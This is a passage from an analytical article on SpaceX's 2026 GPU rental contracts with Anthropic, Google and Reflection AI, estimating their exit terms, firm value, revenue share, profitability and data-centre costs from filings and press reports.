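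The listing is the best explanation of why Musk agreed in April after refusing in 2025, though the evidence is mostly timing and analysts' opinions. By then, SpaceX had also moved its training to Colossus II, and there was a customer desperate enough to take an entire data centre at once.

### From one deal to a business

SpaceX had already let another company use its chips before it rented Anthropic a site it had outgrown. On 19 April it agreed to give the maker of Cursor, which it later bought, computing power at Colossus II in return for data and intellectual property, according to measuredai in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. As soon as the Anthropic deal became public, Peers asked in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Cloud Firm* whether xAI was the next CoreWeave.

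By 20 May SpaceX was telling investors in its prospectus that it expected to sign more such contracts. On 5 June, a week before the listing, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs, which SpaceX had until the end of September to deliver. SpaceX may have needed the time to move its own work elsewhere, but more likely it was still installing the chips. If so, it promised them to a rival before they could have sat idle.

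The Reflection agreement became public ten days after the listing, so the share sale can't have been the only motive. SpaceX still had reasons to want the income. It has to report profits over several quarters before it can join the S&P 500, eWeek notes, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares. Tejas Dessai of the investment firm Global X explained it more simply in May, telling Krietzberg that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working".

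Throughout 2025, Musk refused to rent out unused chips, but a year later SpaceX was looking for customers for chips it had just installed. In July, Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, was still asking whether renting was a "one-off thing" or a permanent part of SpaceX. By then the company was discussing capacity for the Pentagon, and it also held talks with Microsoft over the summer. It kept expanding the Anthropic agreements until October.

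## What do the rental contracts say?

By late October 2026, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power into 2029. It isn't bound to pay most of that, because from early 2027 either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If one did so as soon as the terms allow, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion in rent from December 2026 onwards. Google's contract has a similar termination clause.

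SpaceX left the Anthropic agreements themselves out of its prospectus, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from summaries the two companies wrote for investors. The exit dates in the table are based on the notice periods, and some depend on details neither side has disclosed.

| Contract | GPUs | Full monthly fee | Planned end | Earliest exit on notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 terms | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | November 2026 |
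| Anthropic, October 2026 terms | unclear | about $3.1 billion | 2029, month unclear | April to June 2027 |
| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | June 2029 | April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | unclear | $150 million | probably the end of 2029 | unclear |

### How the Anthropic deal grew

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their first agreements on 3 May, three days before announcing them, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that checks companies' claims against their filings. The announcement didn't include the price, length or exit terms, which SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus on 20 May. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX was still handing over chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the approximate total, but the exact sum is unclear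 because SpaceX didn't disclose the reduced fee.

Anthropic published much larger figures on 26 October, when it registered its own shares for sale. It said it had made and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October, under which it would spend up to $120.5 billion. It would spend about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the passage and calculates that the new monthly fee is 2.48 times the old one.

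It's unclear how many more chips Anthropic gets for the extra money. At the May price per chip, $3.1 billion would rent about 800,000 GPUs. The real number may well be lower, because SpaceX has been installing newer chips, which probably cost more to rent.

SpaceX has disclosed less about the change than Anthropic has. It didn't name Anthropic in its second-quarter or third-quarter report, but in the latter it attributed about $5.03 billion of revenue to a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic a week later. Anthropic's accounts support that identification. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that Anthropic reported receiving $5.0 billion of compute "under short-term commitments" in the same three months, though it didn't name the supplier. The match could be a coincidence, but few companies sell or buy that much compute in a quarter.

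If Customer B is Anthropic, it paid an average of about $1.7 billion a month over the summer. That is more than the $1.25 billion in the June terms and a little over half of what it will owe from December. An amount in that range is roughly what one would expect while SpaceX was still adding chips.

The agreements may also have become longer. The original ones ended in May 2029. Anthropic said only that the agreements extend into 2029, but its total is too large for them to end that May. The 30 monthly payments of $3.1 billion from December 2026 through May 2029 would come to $93 billion. Anthropic would have had to pay the other $27.5 billion from May through November 2026, or about $3.9 billion a month, which is more than the full fee.

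So either the agreements now end later in 2029 or the words "up to" leave a lot of room. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the money would run out somewhere between late July and early December 2029, depending on what Anthropic paid while the capacity was growing. SpaceX's revenue narrows that range:

1. SpaceX earned $1.6 billion from cloud services agreements in the second quarter, almost all of it presumably from Anthropic, and $5.0 billion from Customer B in the third. That makes about $6.6 billion by the end of September.
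2. In October and November, Anthropic probably paid at least its summer average of $1.7 billion a month and at most the full $3.1 billion. That brings the total to between $10 billion and $13 billion.
3. The remaining $108 billion to $110 billion would cover about 35 months at the full fee, counting from December 2026.

On those figures, Anthropic would reach the full $120.5 billion in October or November 2029.

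### Was it a three-year contract or a six-month lease?

When SpaceX first published the terms in May, news reports described a three-year contract worth about $45 billion. Musk contradicted them on 28 May, two weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading. He wrote on X that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and called the deal a "180-day lease", after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. Six months' rent at the full fee is $7.5 billion, a sixth of the reported total. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* described the deal's length as a major consideration for potential buyers of the shares.

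In the passage that Willison quotes from the original prospectus, SpaceX wrote that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, but did not say when notice could begin. SpaceX amended the prospectus on 1 June to say that the right to leave would begin after the first three months.

The three descriptions lead to different dates. This table counts from the signing on 3 May.

| Description | Notice possible from | Earliest end |
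|---|---|---|
| Prospectus of 20 May | 3 May 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
| Musk's post of 28 May, read literally | 30 October 2026 | 28 January 2027 |
| Prospectus from 1 June | about 3 August 2026 | about 1 November 2026 |

Musk most likely got 180 days by adding together the two periods in the amended prospectus, three months followed by 90 days' notice. That total, roughly 180 days, was the shortest time the deal could last, and it could run no later than May 2029. The reports of a three-year contract and Musk's 180 days were therefore both partly right. Read literally, however, his post put the 90 days' notice after the 180 days, which would make the minimum nine months. The prospectus is more reliable than the post, since SpaceX can be sued over mistakes in it and its lawyers had presumably checked the wording.

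"Lease" was still a misleading word for the deal. In another post, Musk wrote that it might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price. That suggests it would expire after six months unless the companies agreed to a new deal. Under the prospectus, it would continue at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 unless someone gave notice. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a company that can leave in 90 days can threaten to do so unless the other accepts a new price.

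Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea, because it might need the compute back. That is plausible, since SpaceX was training Grok 5 at one of the two sites. Anthropic may also have been happy to have an early exit.

The exit right also helped SpaceX argue that it didn't have to file the Anthropic agreement with its regulator. On 29 May, the day after Musk's first post, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX had considered filing it. A company doesn't normally have to publish an ordinary business contract, but it must file one on which its business is "substantially dependent". SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the Anthropic agreements didn't meet that test. They argued that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or could be used for SpaceX's own models. They also said the right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with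 substantial dependence.

In July, Cape Fear Advisors objected in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the contract was worth about $15 billion a year, while all of SpaceX had $18.7 billion in revenue in 2025. SpaceX does depend on a contract that large, but it could lose Anthropic without losing much money if another customer would take the same chips at the same price. The lawyers' argument from the short exit has become weaker, because by October the monthly fee had more than doubled and neither company could give notice before 2027.

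Anthropic, like Musk, seems to view the deal as short-term. Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute "under short-term commitments". If SpaceX supplied that compute, then Anthropic classes the agreements as short-term even though their stated terms run to 2029.

### When can Anthropic or SpaceX leave?

The October terms cover two agreements, each with a noncancelable period during which neither side can leave by giving notice. One period ends in January 2027 and the other in March 2027. Once an agreement's period ends, either company can cancel it with 90 days' written notice, so neither Anthropic's use of the chips nor SpaceX's rental income is guaranteed until 2029.

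Anthropic didn't say on which day in January or March the periods end, so the earliest exit dates could shift by about a month. Cape Fear Advisors expects the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May, which assumes that notice can be given from the start of January and March. If the periods run to the last day of each month, the earliest exits are 1 May and 29 June.

It's also unclear whether a company must wait for the period to end before giving notice. Some contracts let a party give notice during a fixed period so that it can leave as soon as the period ends. Under Anthropic's wording, either party may cancel "following" the noncancelable periods "upon 90 days' advance written notice". The more natural reading is that the 90 days can't start until the period has ended, but only the contracts could confirm this.

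In June, SpaceX told the SEC that either side could use the exit "without adverse contractual consequences", so there was presumably no termination fee. The amended agreements may have kept that term, though neither company has said so. The agreements probably also let a company leave if the other seriously breaks the contract, as most commercial agreements do.

### How much of the $120.5 billion is firm?

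The most that Anthropic must pay from December 2026, if one side leaves as early as it can, depends on four assumptions:

1. SpaceX delivers all the capacity by 1 December, so that Anthropic owes the full $3.1 billion for every month from then on.
2. The noncancelable periods end on 31 January and 31 March, the latest dates that fit Anthropic's description.
3. Notice can begin only when each period has ended, and one of the companies gives it immediately.
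4. Anthropic keeps paying the full fee until the 90 days are over.

The second agreement then ends on 29 June 2027. The seven monthly payments of $3.1 billion from December to June come to $21.7 billion, or about $22 billion.

Even $22 billion is a little too high, because the first agreement would end around 1 May and Anthropic would stop paying that agreement's share of the fee for May and June. The size of that share isn't public, so $22 billion is best treated as a maximum. The table shows how the amount changes if the two agreements are equally large, which is only a guess.

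| Assumption | Rent due from December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pays the full fee on both agreements through June | $21.7 billion |
| Equal agreements, periods end on the last day of the month | $18.6 billion |
| Equal agreements, notice possible from 1 January and 1 March | $15.5 billion |
| Equal agreements, notice given early so that each ends with its noncancelable period | $9.3 billion |

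Late delivery would lower all four figures. Anthropic expected the last of the capacity in December but didn't promise that the full fee would start on the first of the month.

The ceiling of $22 billion is about 18% of $120.5 billion. That share slightly understates how firm the deal is, because the $120.5 billion seems to include the rent since May, most of which Anthropic had already paid by December. Adding the $10 billion to $13 billion for those months raises the firm part to as much as $32 billion to $35 billion, or a little over a quarter of the total. The rest depends on both companies staying in the deal, and both may have good reasons to stay.

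The amendments made the deal larger and harder to leave. Under the June terms, Anthropic was committed for about six months from May, or at most $7.5 billion of the roughly $45 billion total. That commitment has grown since then partly because months have passed, but also because neither company can now end the deal before spring 2027. SpaceX is therefore assured of a customer, and Anthropic of the chips, through the winter.

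The gap between headline and firm value was just as wide when SpaceX was selling its shares. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported in June that the Anthropic and Google contracts would be worth a combined $70 billion or more if nobody ended them early. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that month that no more than about $9 billion was firm. That estimate was probably too low, because it counted only three months of Anthropic's rent and omitted the initial three-month period that SpaceX had just added to the prospectus. Including those months raises the maximum to about $13 billion.

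### What Google agreed to

SpaceX signed its contract with Google on 5 June and described it in a filing the same day. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and related equipment. Those payments total $30.4 billion over 33 months, consistent with the figure of about $30 billion in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google would pay a reduced, undisclosed fee until the end of September, while SpaceX was installing capacity. Virginia Business reported that Google, like Anthropic, keeps ownership of its models and data.

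Google called the deal bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for businesses, according to The Next Web. "Bridge" suggests that Google wanted the chips to cover a temporary shortage, although it agreed to a nearly three-year contract.

Google had two ways to end the contract. The first, which only Google could use, depended on delivery. SpaceX had to provide the agreed number of GPUs by 30 September, with a month's grace. If it still fell short, Google could end the contract immediately, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionately less. With 99,000 GPUs instead of 110,000, for example, the fee would fall by a tenth, to $828 million.

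Either company can also end the contract for any reason after 31 December 2026, on 90 days' notice. Notice on 1 January would end it around 1 April 2027. Assuming SpaceX delivered in full, Google is therefore bound to pay for six months, from October to March, a total of about $5.5 billion, or 18% of the contract's full value. In June, before SpaceX had delivered anything, Google was arguably not bound to pay anything.

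The delivery deadline is further evidence that SpaceX was still installing the chips in June. If they had already been in place, Google would have had little reason to negotiate a right to leave over missing hardware. Cape Fear Advisors adds that a company with 110,000 idle GPUs probably wouldn't have waited until October to charge the full fee, since three more months of it would have brought in $2.76 billion. But Google may not have needed the chips as early as July.

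There is little direct evidence of whether SpaceX met the deadline. Google evidently hadn't ended the contract by late November, when Musk said it was interested in renting more. But if SpaceX missed the deadline, Google could have stayed and accepted fewer chips at a lower fee.

### Why do some reports say $800 million?

Some news reports put Google's rent at about $800 million a month, compared with $920 million in SpaceX's filing. The difference is too big to be rounding and would come to nearly $4 billion over the whole contract. No published account of the contract explains it.

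There is no direct evidence that SpaceX delivered too few chips, but a shortfall could explain the reported $800 million payment because the contract allows for a lower fee. That payment would match about 96,000 GPUs, or 87% of the agreed number, although any payment below $920 million could be matched to a shortfall in the same way. The reports may instead have relied on an estimate or on a single month's payment.

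SpaceX's silence doesn't rule out a change to Google's fee. US companies use filings called current reports to announce important events between quarterly results, including major new contracts and amendments. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten such reports from SpaceX between the June prospectus and the end of October, and only one, about the Cursor acquisition, announced a major agreement. SpaceX hadn't used one to announce the far larger change to Anthropic's terms, so it might not have announced a reduction in Google's fee either. Still, $920 million is a much better supported figure for the price Google and SpaceX agreed on, because SpaceX stated it in a filing.

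### Reflection AI and the smaller deals

Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026. At that rate, the $6.3 billion total that eWeek reported would cover 42 months, through the end of 2029. That total is about two months of Anthropic's rent at the full October rate.

Reflection's exit terms are unclear, but they probably resemble the others. SpaceX wrote in its August report that either party could generally end a cloud services agreement on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". In October it described the agreements as typically lasting three years, with the same notice. If Reflection has those terms, the two companies are committed only for the initial period and the notice period.

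The April deal with the maker of Cursor was a barter with no disclosed rent. Since August, the chips covered by that deal have been used for a business that SpaceX owns.

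## Do the rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue?

Compute rentals to Anthropic and Google supplied less than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the latest for which SpaceX has published results. Anthropic supplied about 34.5%, and Google probably no more than another 4%. Both companies' payments were due to rise sharply after September, and the widely reported claim that the rentals supply more than half may become true once Anthropic starts paying its full fee, which it expected to do in December.

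The rentals belong to SpaceX's Super Intelligence segment, which brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.575 billion in revenue, or 52%. Analysts had expected only $6.47 billion from the segment, according to Gerut. The segment also includes Grok, Cursor and the social network X, so the rentals' share is smaller, though the two shares are easy to confuse.

### What the $7.56 billion includes

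SpaceX divides the segment's revenue into advertising ($538 million) and "solutions and infrastructure" ($7.022 billion), EconoTimes reports. The rentals are part of solutions and infrastructure, which made up 48% of the company's revenue, so they brought in less than half.

The rentals brought in less than half of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter. They are counted under solutions and infrastructure, which also includes $608 million from Cursor. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, dates the completion of the takeover to 14 August, so the quarter includes only about seven weeks of Cursor's sales. Without Cursor, solutions and infrastructure brought in $6.41 billion, or 44% of SpaceX's revenue, and some of that came from Grok and X subscriptions.

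The table breaks down SpaceX's total revenue for the quarter. "Customer B" is SpaceX's label for its largest customer, almost certainly Anthropic. The figure for other solutions and infrastructure is what remains after subtracting Customer B and Cursor.

| Source of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer B | $5.03 billion | 34.5% |
| Cursor, from 14 August | $0.61 billion | 4.2% |
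| Other solutions and infrastructure, including Google, Reflection AI and subscriptions | $1.39 billion | 9.5% |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | 3.7% |
| Connectivity, mainly Starlink | $5.25 billion | 36.0% |
| Space | $1.77 billion | 12.1% |

Anthropic (Customer B) paid SpaceX slightly less than the Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, earned. Headlines about AI overtaking Starlink were right only about the AI segment as a whole.

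### Who is Customer B?

Under US accounting rules, a listed company must disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue. It must give the amount and the segment involved but doesn't have to name the customer, so many companies use letters instead. SpaceX does this in its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, *Form 10-Q* (2026). The rules treat the whole US federal government as one customer, which is presumably Customer A in SpaceX's report. The government supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

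SpaceX described Customer B only as a buyer of computing power from its AI unit. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, citing only one unnamed person. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX didn't respond, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

One anonymous source is weak evidence, but none of SpaceX's other known tenants could have paid as much as Customer B did. Three months at the full fee would be $2.76 billion for Google, which didn't yet owe the full fee, and $450 million for Reflection AI. Customer B's payments also match the figure in Anthropic's accounts.

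The second-quarter figures also suggest that Customer B is Anthropic. Customer B supplied 19.5% of revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, which works out at about $1.5 billion. Google signed its contract on 5 June, so it couldn't have owed that much by the end of the month. For Anthropic, $1.5 billion would be about 60% of two months' rent at the original full fee, which is plausible because it paid a reduced fee in May and June.

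### Did Google pay anything before October?

Google's full fee began in October, but its contract set a reduced fee for the months before that. Google therefore probably paid something in the third quarter, unless SpaceX delivered almost no compute until the end of the quarter.

SpaceX hasn't disclosed the amount, but its other figures give a rough upper limit:

1. After subtracting Customer B and Cursor, $1.39 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue remains.
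2. Some of that came from products SpaceX had before the rentals, such as Grok and X subscriptions. In 2025, solutions and infrastructure earned $1.357 billion, or about $340 million a quarter, according to *Financial Review* (2026), an unofficial compilation of SpaceX's accounts. These products probably earn at least as much now, since SpaceX gave growing use of Grok as one reason for the segment's higher revenue. That leaves about $1.05 billion.
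3. If Reflection AI paid its $450 million in full, about $600 million remains for Google and any smaller tenants.

On this estimate, Google supplied at most about 4% of SpaceX's revenue, and Anthropic and Google together supplied at most about 39%. If Reflection paid nothing, Google could have paid as much as $1.05 billion. That would bring the combined share to about 42%, still less than half.

SpaceX earned $1.6 billion from cloud services agreements in the second quarter, slightly more than the roughly $1.5 billion from Customer B. Google may have paid some of the difference in June, and some may be rounding. SpaceX may also have booked revenue for the chips it supplied to Cursor's maker before the takeover, since companies can count what they receive in a barter as revenue.

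### How the share has grown

Before the rentals began, AI brought in about a sixth of SpaceX's revenue. Two quarters later it brought in more than half.

| Period | Total revenue | AI / Super Intelligence revenue | Segment's share | Customer B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $18.7 billion | $3.2 billion | 17% | none |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% | none |
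| Second quarter of 2026 | $7.8 billion | $2.56 billion | 33% | 19.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $14.6 billion | $7.56 billion | 52% | 34.5% |

In 2025 the segment made most of its money from advertising, which brought in $1.844 billion of its $3.2 billion in revenue, according to *Financial Review*. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the AI unit, including X, earned about a third less in the first quarter of 2026 than Twitter alone had once earned in a quarter.

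The rentals changed that within weeks. The new agreements supplied 63% of the segment's second-quarter revenue, so The Next Web overstates in saying that the revenue came "almost entirely" from renting out GPUs. That description fits the growth better, since the new agreements accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the increase from about $740 million a year earlier.

The popular claim would be correct if it were about revenue growth. SpaceX's revenue was $9.9 billion higher in the third quarter than in the first, and Customer B (Anthropic) supplied $5.0 billion of that increase, or 51%. Adding Google would raise the share slightly.

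Starlink's share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 55% in the second quarter to 36% in the third, even though Starlink was growing quickly. Fortune (2026) put its second-quarter revenue at $4.29 billion, and the Connectivity segment earned 22% more than that in the third quarter.

### When would the claim become true?

The claim is much stronger from December, when Anthropic expected its fee to reach about $3.1 billion a month. Adding $0.8 billion for Google, the lower of the two reported figures, makes $3.9 billion a month, or $11.7 billion a quarter. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, excluding Customer B's payments, was about $9.5 billion. If that stayed the same, the two tenants would supply 55% of revenue, or 56% using Google's contractual fee of $920 million a month.

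This calculation assumes that SpaceX delivers all the promised chips on time and that Anthropic and Google pay in full. It also counts some of Google's money twice, because the $9.5 billion includes whatever Google paid over the summer. Removing $600 million, the most Google is likely to have paid, would raise the 55% to about 57%.

The assumption that the rest of SpaceX stops growing is doubtful. Revenue from everything except Customer B rose 52%, from about $6.3 billion in the second quarter to $9.5 billion in the third. If it rose another 23%, it would match the two tenants' $11.7 billion, and the claim would be false again.

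Some of that growth is nearly certain. Cursor's revenue will count for a full quarter instead of seven weeks, which would add about $560 million at the same daily rate. Starlink gained 1.6 million subscribers in the third quarter, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had predicted, but the new subscribers will pay for all of the next quarter. The Space segment is harder to predict. Its revenue jumped from $962 million to $1.77 billion in one quarter, and there is no particular reason to expect another such jump.

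The claim would also be false if SpaceX met its own target. In August its finance chief said a revenue run rate of $100 billion in December was within reach, Fortune reported. That is about $8.3 billion for the month, and the two tenants' $3.9 billion would be 47% of it. They would supply more than half only if SpaceX's December revenue were below $7.8 billion, a run rate of about $94 billion.

The table shows how the two tenants' share of SpaceX's revenue depends on revenue from the rest of the company, assuming the tenants pay $11.7 billion in the quarter.

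| Assumption about all other revenue | Other revenue per quarter | Tenants' share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the third quarter of 2026 | $9.5 billion | 55% |
| Same, plus a full quarter of Cursor | $10.1 billion | 54% |
| Full quarter of Cursor, and Connectivity grows 10% a quarter for two quarters | $11.2 billion | 51% |
| All other revenue grows 23% | $11.7 billion | 50% |
| SpaceX keeps up a run rate of $100 billion | $13.3 billion | 47% |

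The 10% growth rate for Connectivity is only an illustration, and a cautious one after a quarter of 22% growth. The $100 billion is a target. In its October report, SpaceX listed its expected run rate among the forecasts that investors shouldn't place "undue reliance" on.

SpaceX could get more than half its revenue from renting out compute even if Anthropic and Google supplied less than half, because rent from other companies would raise the rental share of revenue while lowering those two companies' share. Patra and Kapadia (2026) report in *SpaceX postQ* that cloud services were expected to lead SpaceX's near-term growth. SpaceX has since signed further agreements and is preparing more capacity for outside customers.

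If SpaceX's other revenue stayed flat, rent from Anthropic and Google would exceed half of the total once Anthropic paid more than about $2.4 billion in a month. Anthropic paid an average of $1.7 billion a month over the summer, so it may have passed $2.4 billion in October or November, and it should do so by December if the chips arrive on time. The claim may therefore have been true in the month The New York Times published its story, but nobody outside the companies could have known that from the published accounts.

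Over the whole fourth quarter, the rentals could bring in either more or less than half of SpaceX's revenue. Anthropic would pay $6.5 billion if its payments stayed at their summer average until December, and $9.3 billion if it paid the full fee from October. With Google's rent, the two tenants would supply between 48% and 56% of revenue, again if everything else stayed flat.

The claim is more likely to be true in the first quarter of 2027, when both tenants should pay full fees for all three months and neither could yet have left by giving notice. It would also be easier to check then, because Google's full fee would probably make up more than 10% of SpaceX's quarterly revenue, and SpaceX would have to disclose Google's share separately, under another letter. SpaceX's annual report for 2026 may be less useful, because Google pays the full fee for only three months of that year and will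 probably account for less than 10% of annual revenue.

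## Do the rentals make a profit?

The rentals almost certainly make an operating profit, but they haven't earned back the cash that SpaceX is putting into data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, the Super Intelligence segment had operating income of $431 million, compared with $2.37 billion for Connectivity, Starlink's segment. It spent $16.4 billion on capital expenditure that quarter, more than twice its revenue.

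Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including a share of the price of equipment bought earlier. Cash flow includes the full price of equipment when the company pays for it. A company building data centres quickly can therefore report a profit while its bank balance falls. Peers reports in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX burned $16 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion.

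| Period | Segment revenue | Segment operating income | Segment capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | −$2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | −$1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $16.4 billion |

The segment earned less than 6 cents of operating profit per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while Connectivity earned 45 cents. But the segment also pays for Grok's development, X and Cursor, so its profit is a poor measure of what the rentals alone earn.

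Comparing the first and third quarters gives a rough idea of what the rentals earn. The segment's result improved by $2.9 billion between them, while Customer B, almost certainly Anthropic, went from paying nothing to paying $5.03 billion. If nothing else had changed, SpaceX would have kept about 58 cents of each dollar Anthropic paid, but much else did change, including the arrival of Cursor. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the older chips at Colossus, which was already part of the first-quarter loss, so it overstates how profitable it would be to buy new chips and rent them out.

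SpaceX's net income for the quarter was higher still, at $4.4 billion, but Gerut puts the whole company's operating income at $2.79 billion. The rest of the profit came from outside its operations, so it isn't evidence that the rentals are profitable.

### Why the life of a chip matters

Accountants spread the price of a GPU over the years they expect it to be useful, and the charge for each period is called depreciation. If a GPU and its share of the data centre cost $60,000, the charge is $1,000 a month over a five-year life or $1,667 a month over a three-year life. The company pays the same cash either way, but its reported profit is $667 a month lower with the three-year life.

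SpaceX's AI capital expenditure was about $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The table shows that sum spread over different useful lives.

| Assumed useful life | Depreciation per quarter |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.3 billion |
| 4 years | $2.5 billion |
| 5 years | $2.0 billion |
| 6 years | $1.7 billion |

Shortening the depreciation period from five years to four would add $500 million a quarter in depreciation expense, more than the segment's operating income. The effect on the third quarter would have been smaller, because depreciation starts only when equipment is ready for use, and buildings last far longer than chips. But SpaceX will eventually have to deduct nearly all of the $40 billion from its profits, and it is still buying more equipment.

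This is also why the segment can look much healthier on adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, taxes, depreciation and some other costs. On its August results call, SpaceX reported second-quarter adjusted EBITDA of $1.1 billion for the segment and an operating loss of $1.3 billion (SpaceX, 2026, transcript). The blog Live in the Future points out that the resulting margin of roughly 44% resembles a mature cloud company's until depreciation is included. The blog assumes depreciation over five years, which it calls standard for GPU clusters.

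Whether five years is realistic depends more on how long customers will pay well for the chips than on when the chips break. Anthropic's agreements end in 2029 at the latest, so a chip installed in 2026 would need another use for its last two years or so. Musk thinks old chips may hold their value. He told analysts in August that smaller models were becoming more capable, and that even an H100 might one day run an AI comparable to a human engineer. That could well happen, but newer chips would run the same model too, probably with less electricity, and the rent on an H100 depends on what those newer chips cost.

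### What a GPU earns

Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or roughly $8,400 per chip. That works out to $11.50 an hour, more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay per chip in the spring. The type of chip probably explains much of the difference, since about two-thirds of Anthropic's original GPUs could have come from Colossus, which mostly uses Hoppers, an older Nvidia generation. Google also signed later, in a tight market. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, said in August that the terms were improving with each agreement.

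Both prices look high next to the roughly $2 to $4 an hour that cloud companies commonly advertised for H100s in 2025. Those rates are a year old and apply to an older chip, so they're a poor guide to what Google could have paid elsewhere in 2026. Rents for large clusters were still rising in December, according to the Taiwanese newspaper that reported Musk's search for outside capacity.

The fee has to cover the GPUs and the equipment that comes with them, as well as the building, electricity, cooling, staff and repairs. Most of the expense is the hardware, and electricity is a surprisingly small part. Each GPU uses 1.4 kilowatts, plus a fifth more for cooling and other overheads. At an assumed but plausible price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $100 a month per GPU.

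Musk told his engineers that revenue per GPU was what mattered, and Grok does badly by that measure. Colossus and Colossus II had about 770,000 GPUs, according to known counts. Anthropic had at least 325,000 of them, so SpaceX may have kept roughly 400,000 over the summer. The table compares what the chips SpaceX kept earned with the rents.

| Use of the chips | Revenue per GPU per month | Per hour |
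|---|---|---|
| Google's contract | $8,400 | $11.50 |
| Anthropic's June terms | $3,850 | $5.30 |
| All third-quarter segment revenue except Customer B's, spread over 400,000 GPUs | $2,100 | $2.90 |
| Grok and X subscriptions and similar products at their 2025 level, spread over 400,000 GPUs | $280 | $0.40 |

The figure in the third row is far too high for Grok because it includes X's advertising, Cursor's sales and any rent from Google and Reflection AI. Even so, it is little more than half of Anthropic's rate. The figure in the last row is too low because Grok has grown. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said use of the models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 in July. If revenue had also tripled, it would have been about $850 a month per GPU.

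The number of chips SpaceX kept is uncertain, but even the third row would match Anthropic's rate only if that number were below about 220,000. The comparison means that SpaceX gave up a lot of rent to keep developing Grok. It doesn't mean that Grok's users pay too little for each answer, because many of the chips SpaceX kept were training future models or weren't yet in full use.

### Did Colossus II cost $2.7 million per megawatt?

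In May, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* gave a much more favorable estimate of the rentals. PitchBook had found that an early draft of the prospectus listed a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II, a figure SpaceX later removed. Combining this with Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook concluded that SpaceX would recover its investment in under a month, or in 2.2 months if the cost were twice as high. The two results don't quite agree, since half of 2.2 months is more than one month.

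In the confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX put its "data center construction costs" at $2.7 million per megawatt, against an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. It called the site Macrohard at the time. SpaceX didn't state outright whether its figure included chips, but the figure almost certainly excludes them.

At 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, a megawatt supports about 700 GPUs. If $2.7 million paid for everything, each GPU would have cost less than $4,000, including its share of the building, but Nvidia's data-centre chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. The draft mentions construction and power infrastructure as separate costs, so the $2.7 million may exclude some of the electrical equipment as well. Musk said in August that SpaceX builds more power and cooling than it needs because GPUs are expensive by comparison.

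SpaceX's actual spending suggests a cost at least nine times as high. Tunguz, a technology investor and blogger, puts the AI segment's capital expenditure at $12.7 billion in 2025, when installed compute grew by about 0.5 gigawatts, or about $25 million per megawatt. In the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX spent $40 billion and added 0.9 gigawatts, or about $44 million per megawatt.

Anthropic's original 325,000 GPUs would draw about 455 megawatts at the same 1.4 kilowatts each. The table shows how many months of rent would cover the investment based on that figure, excluding running costs.

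| Cost per megawatt | Basis | Cost of 455 megawatts | Months of Anthropic's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.7 million | Draft prospectus, construction only | $1.2 billion | 1 |
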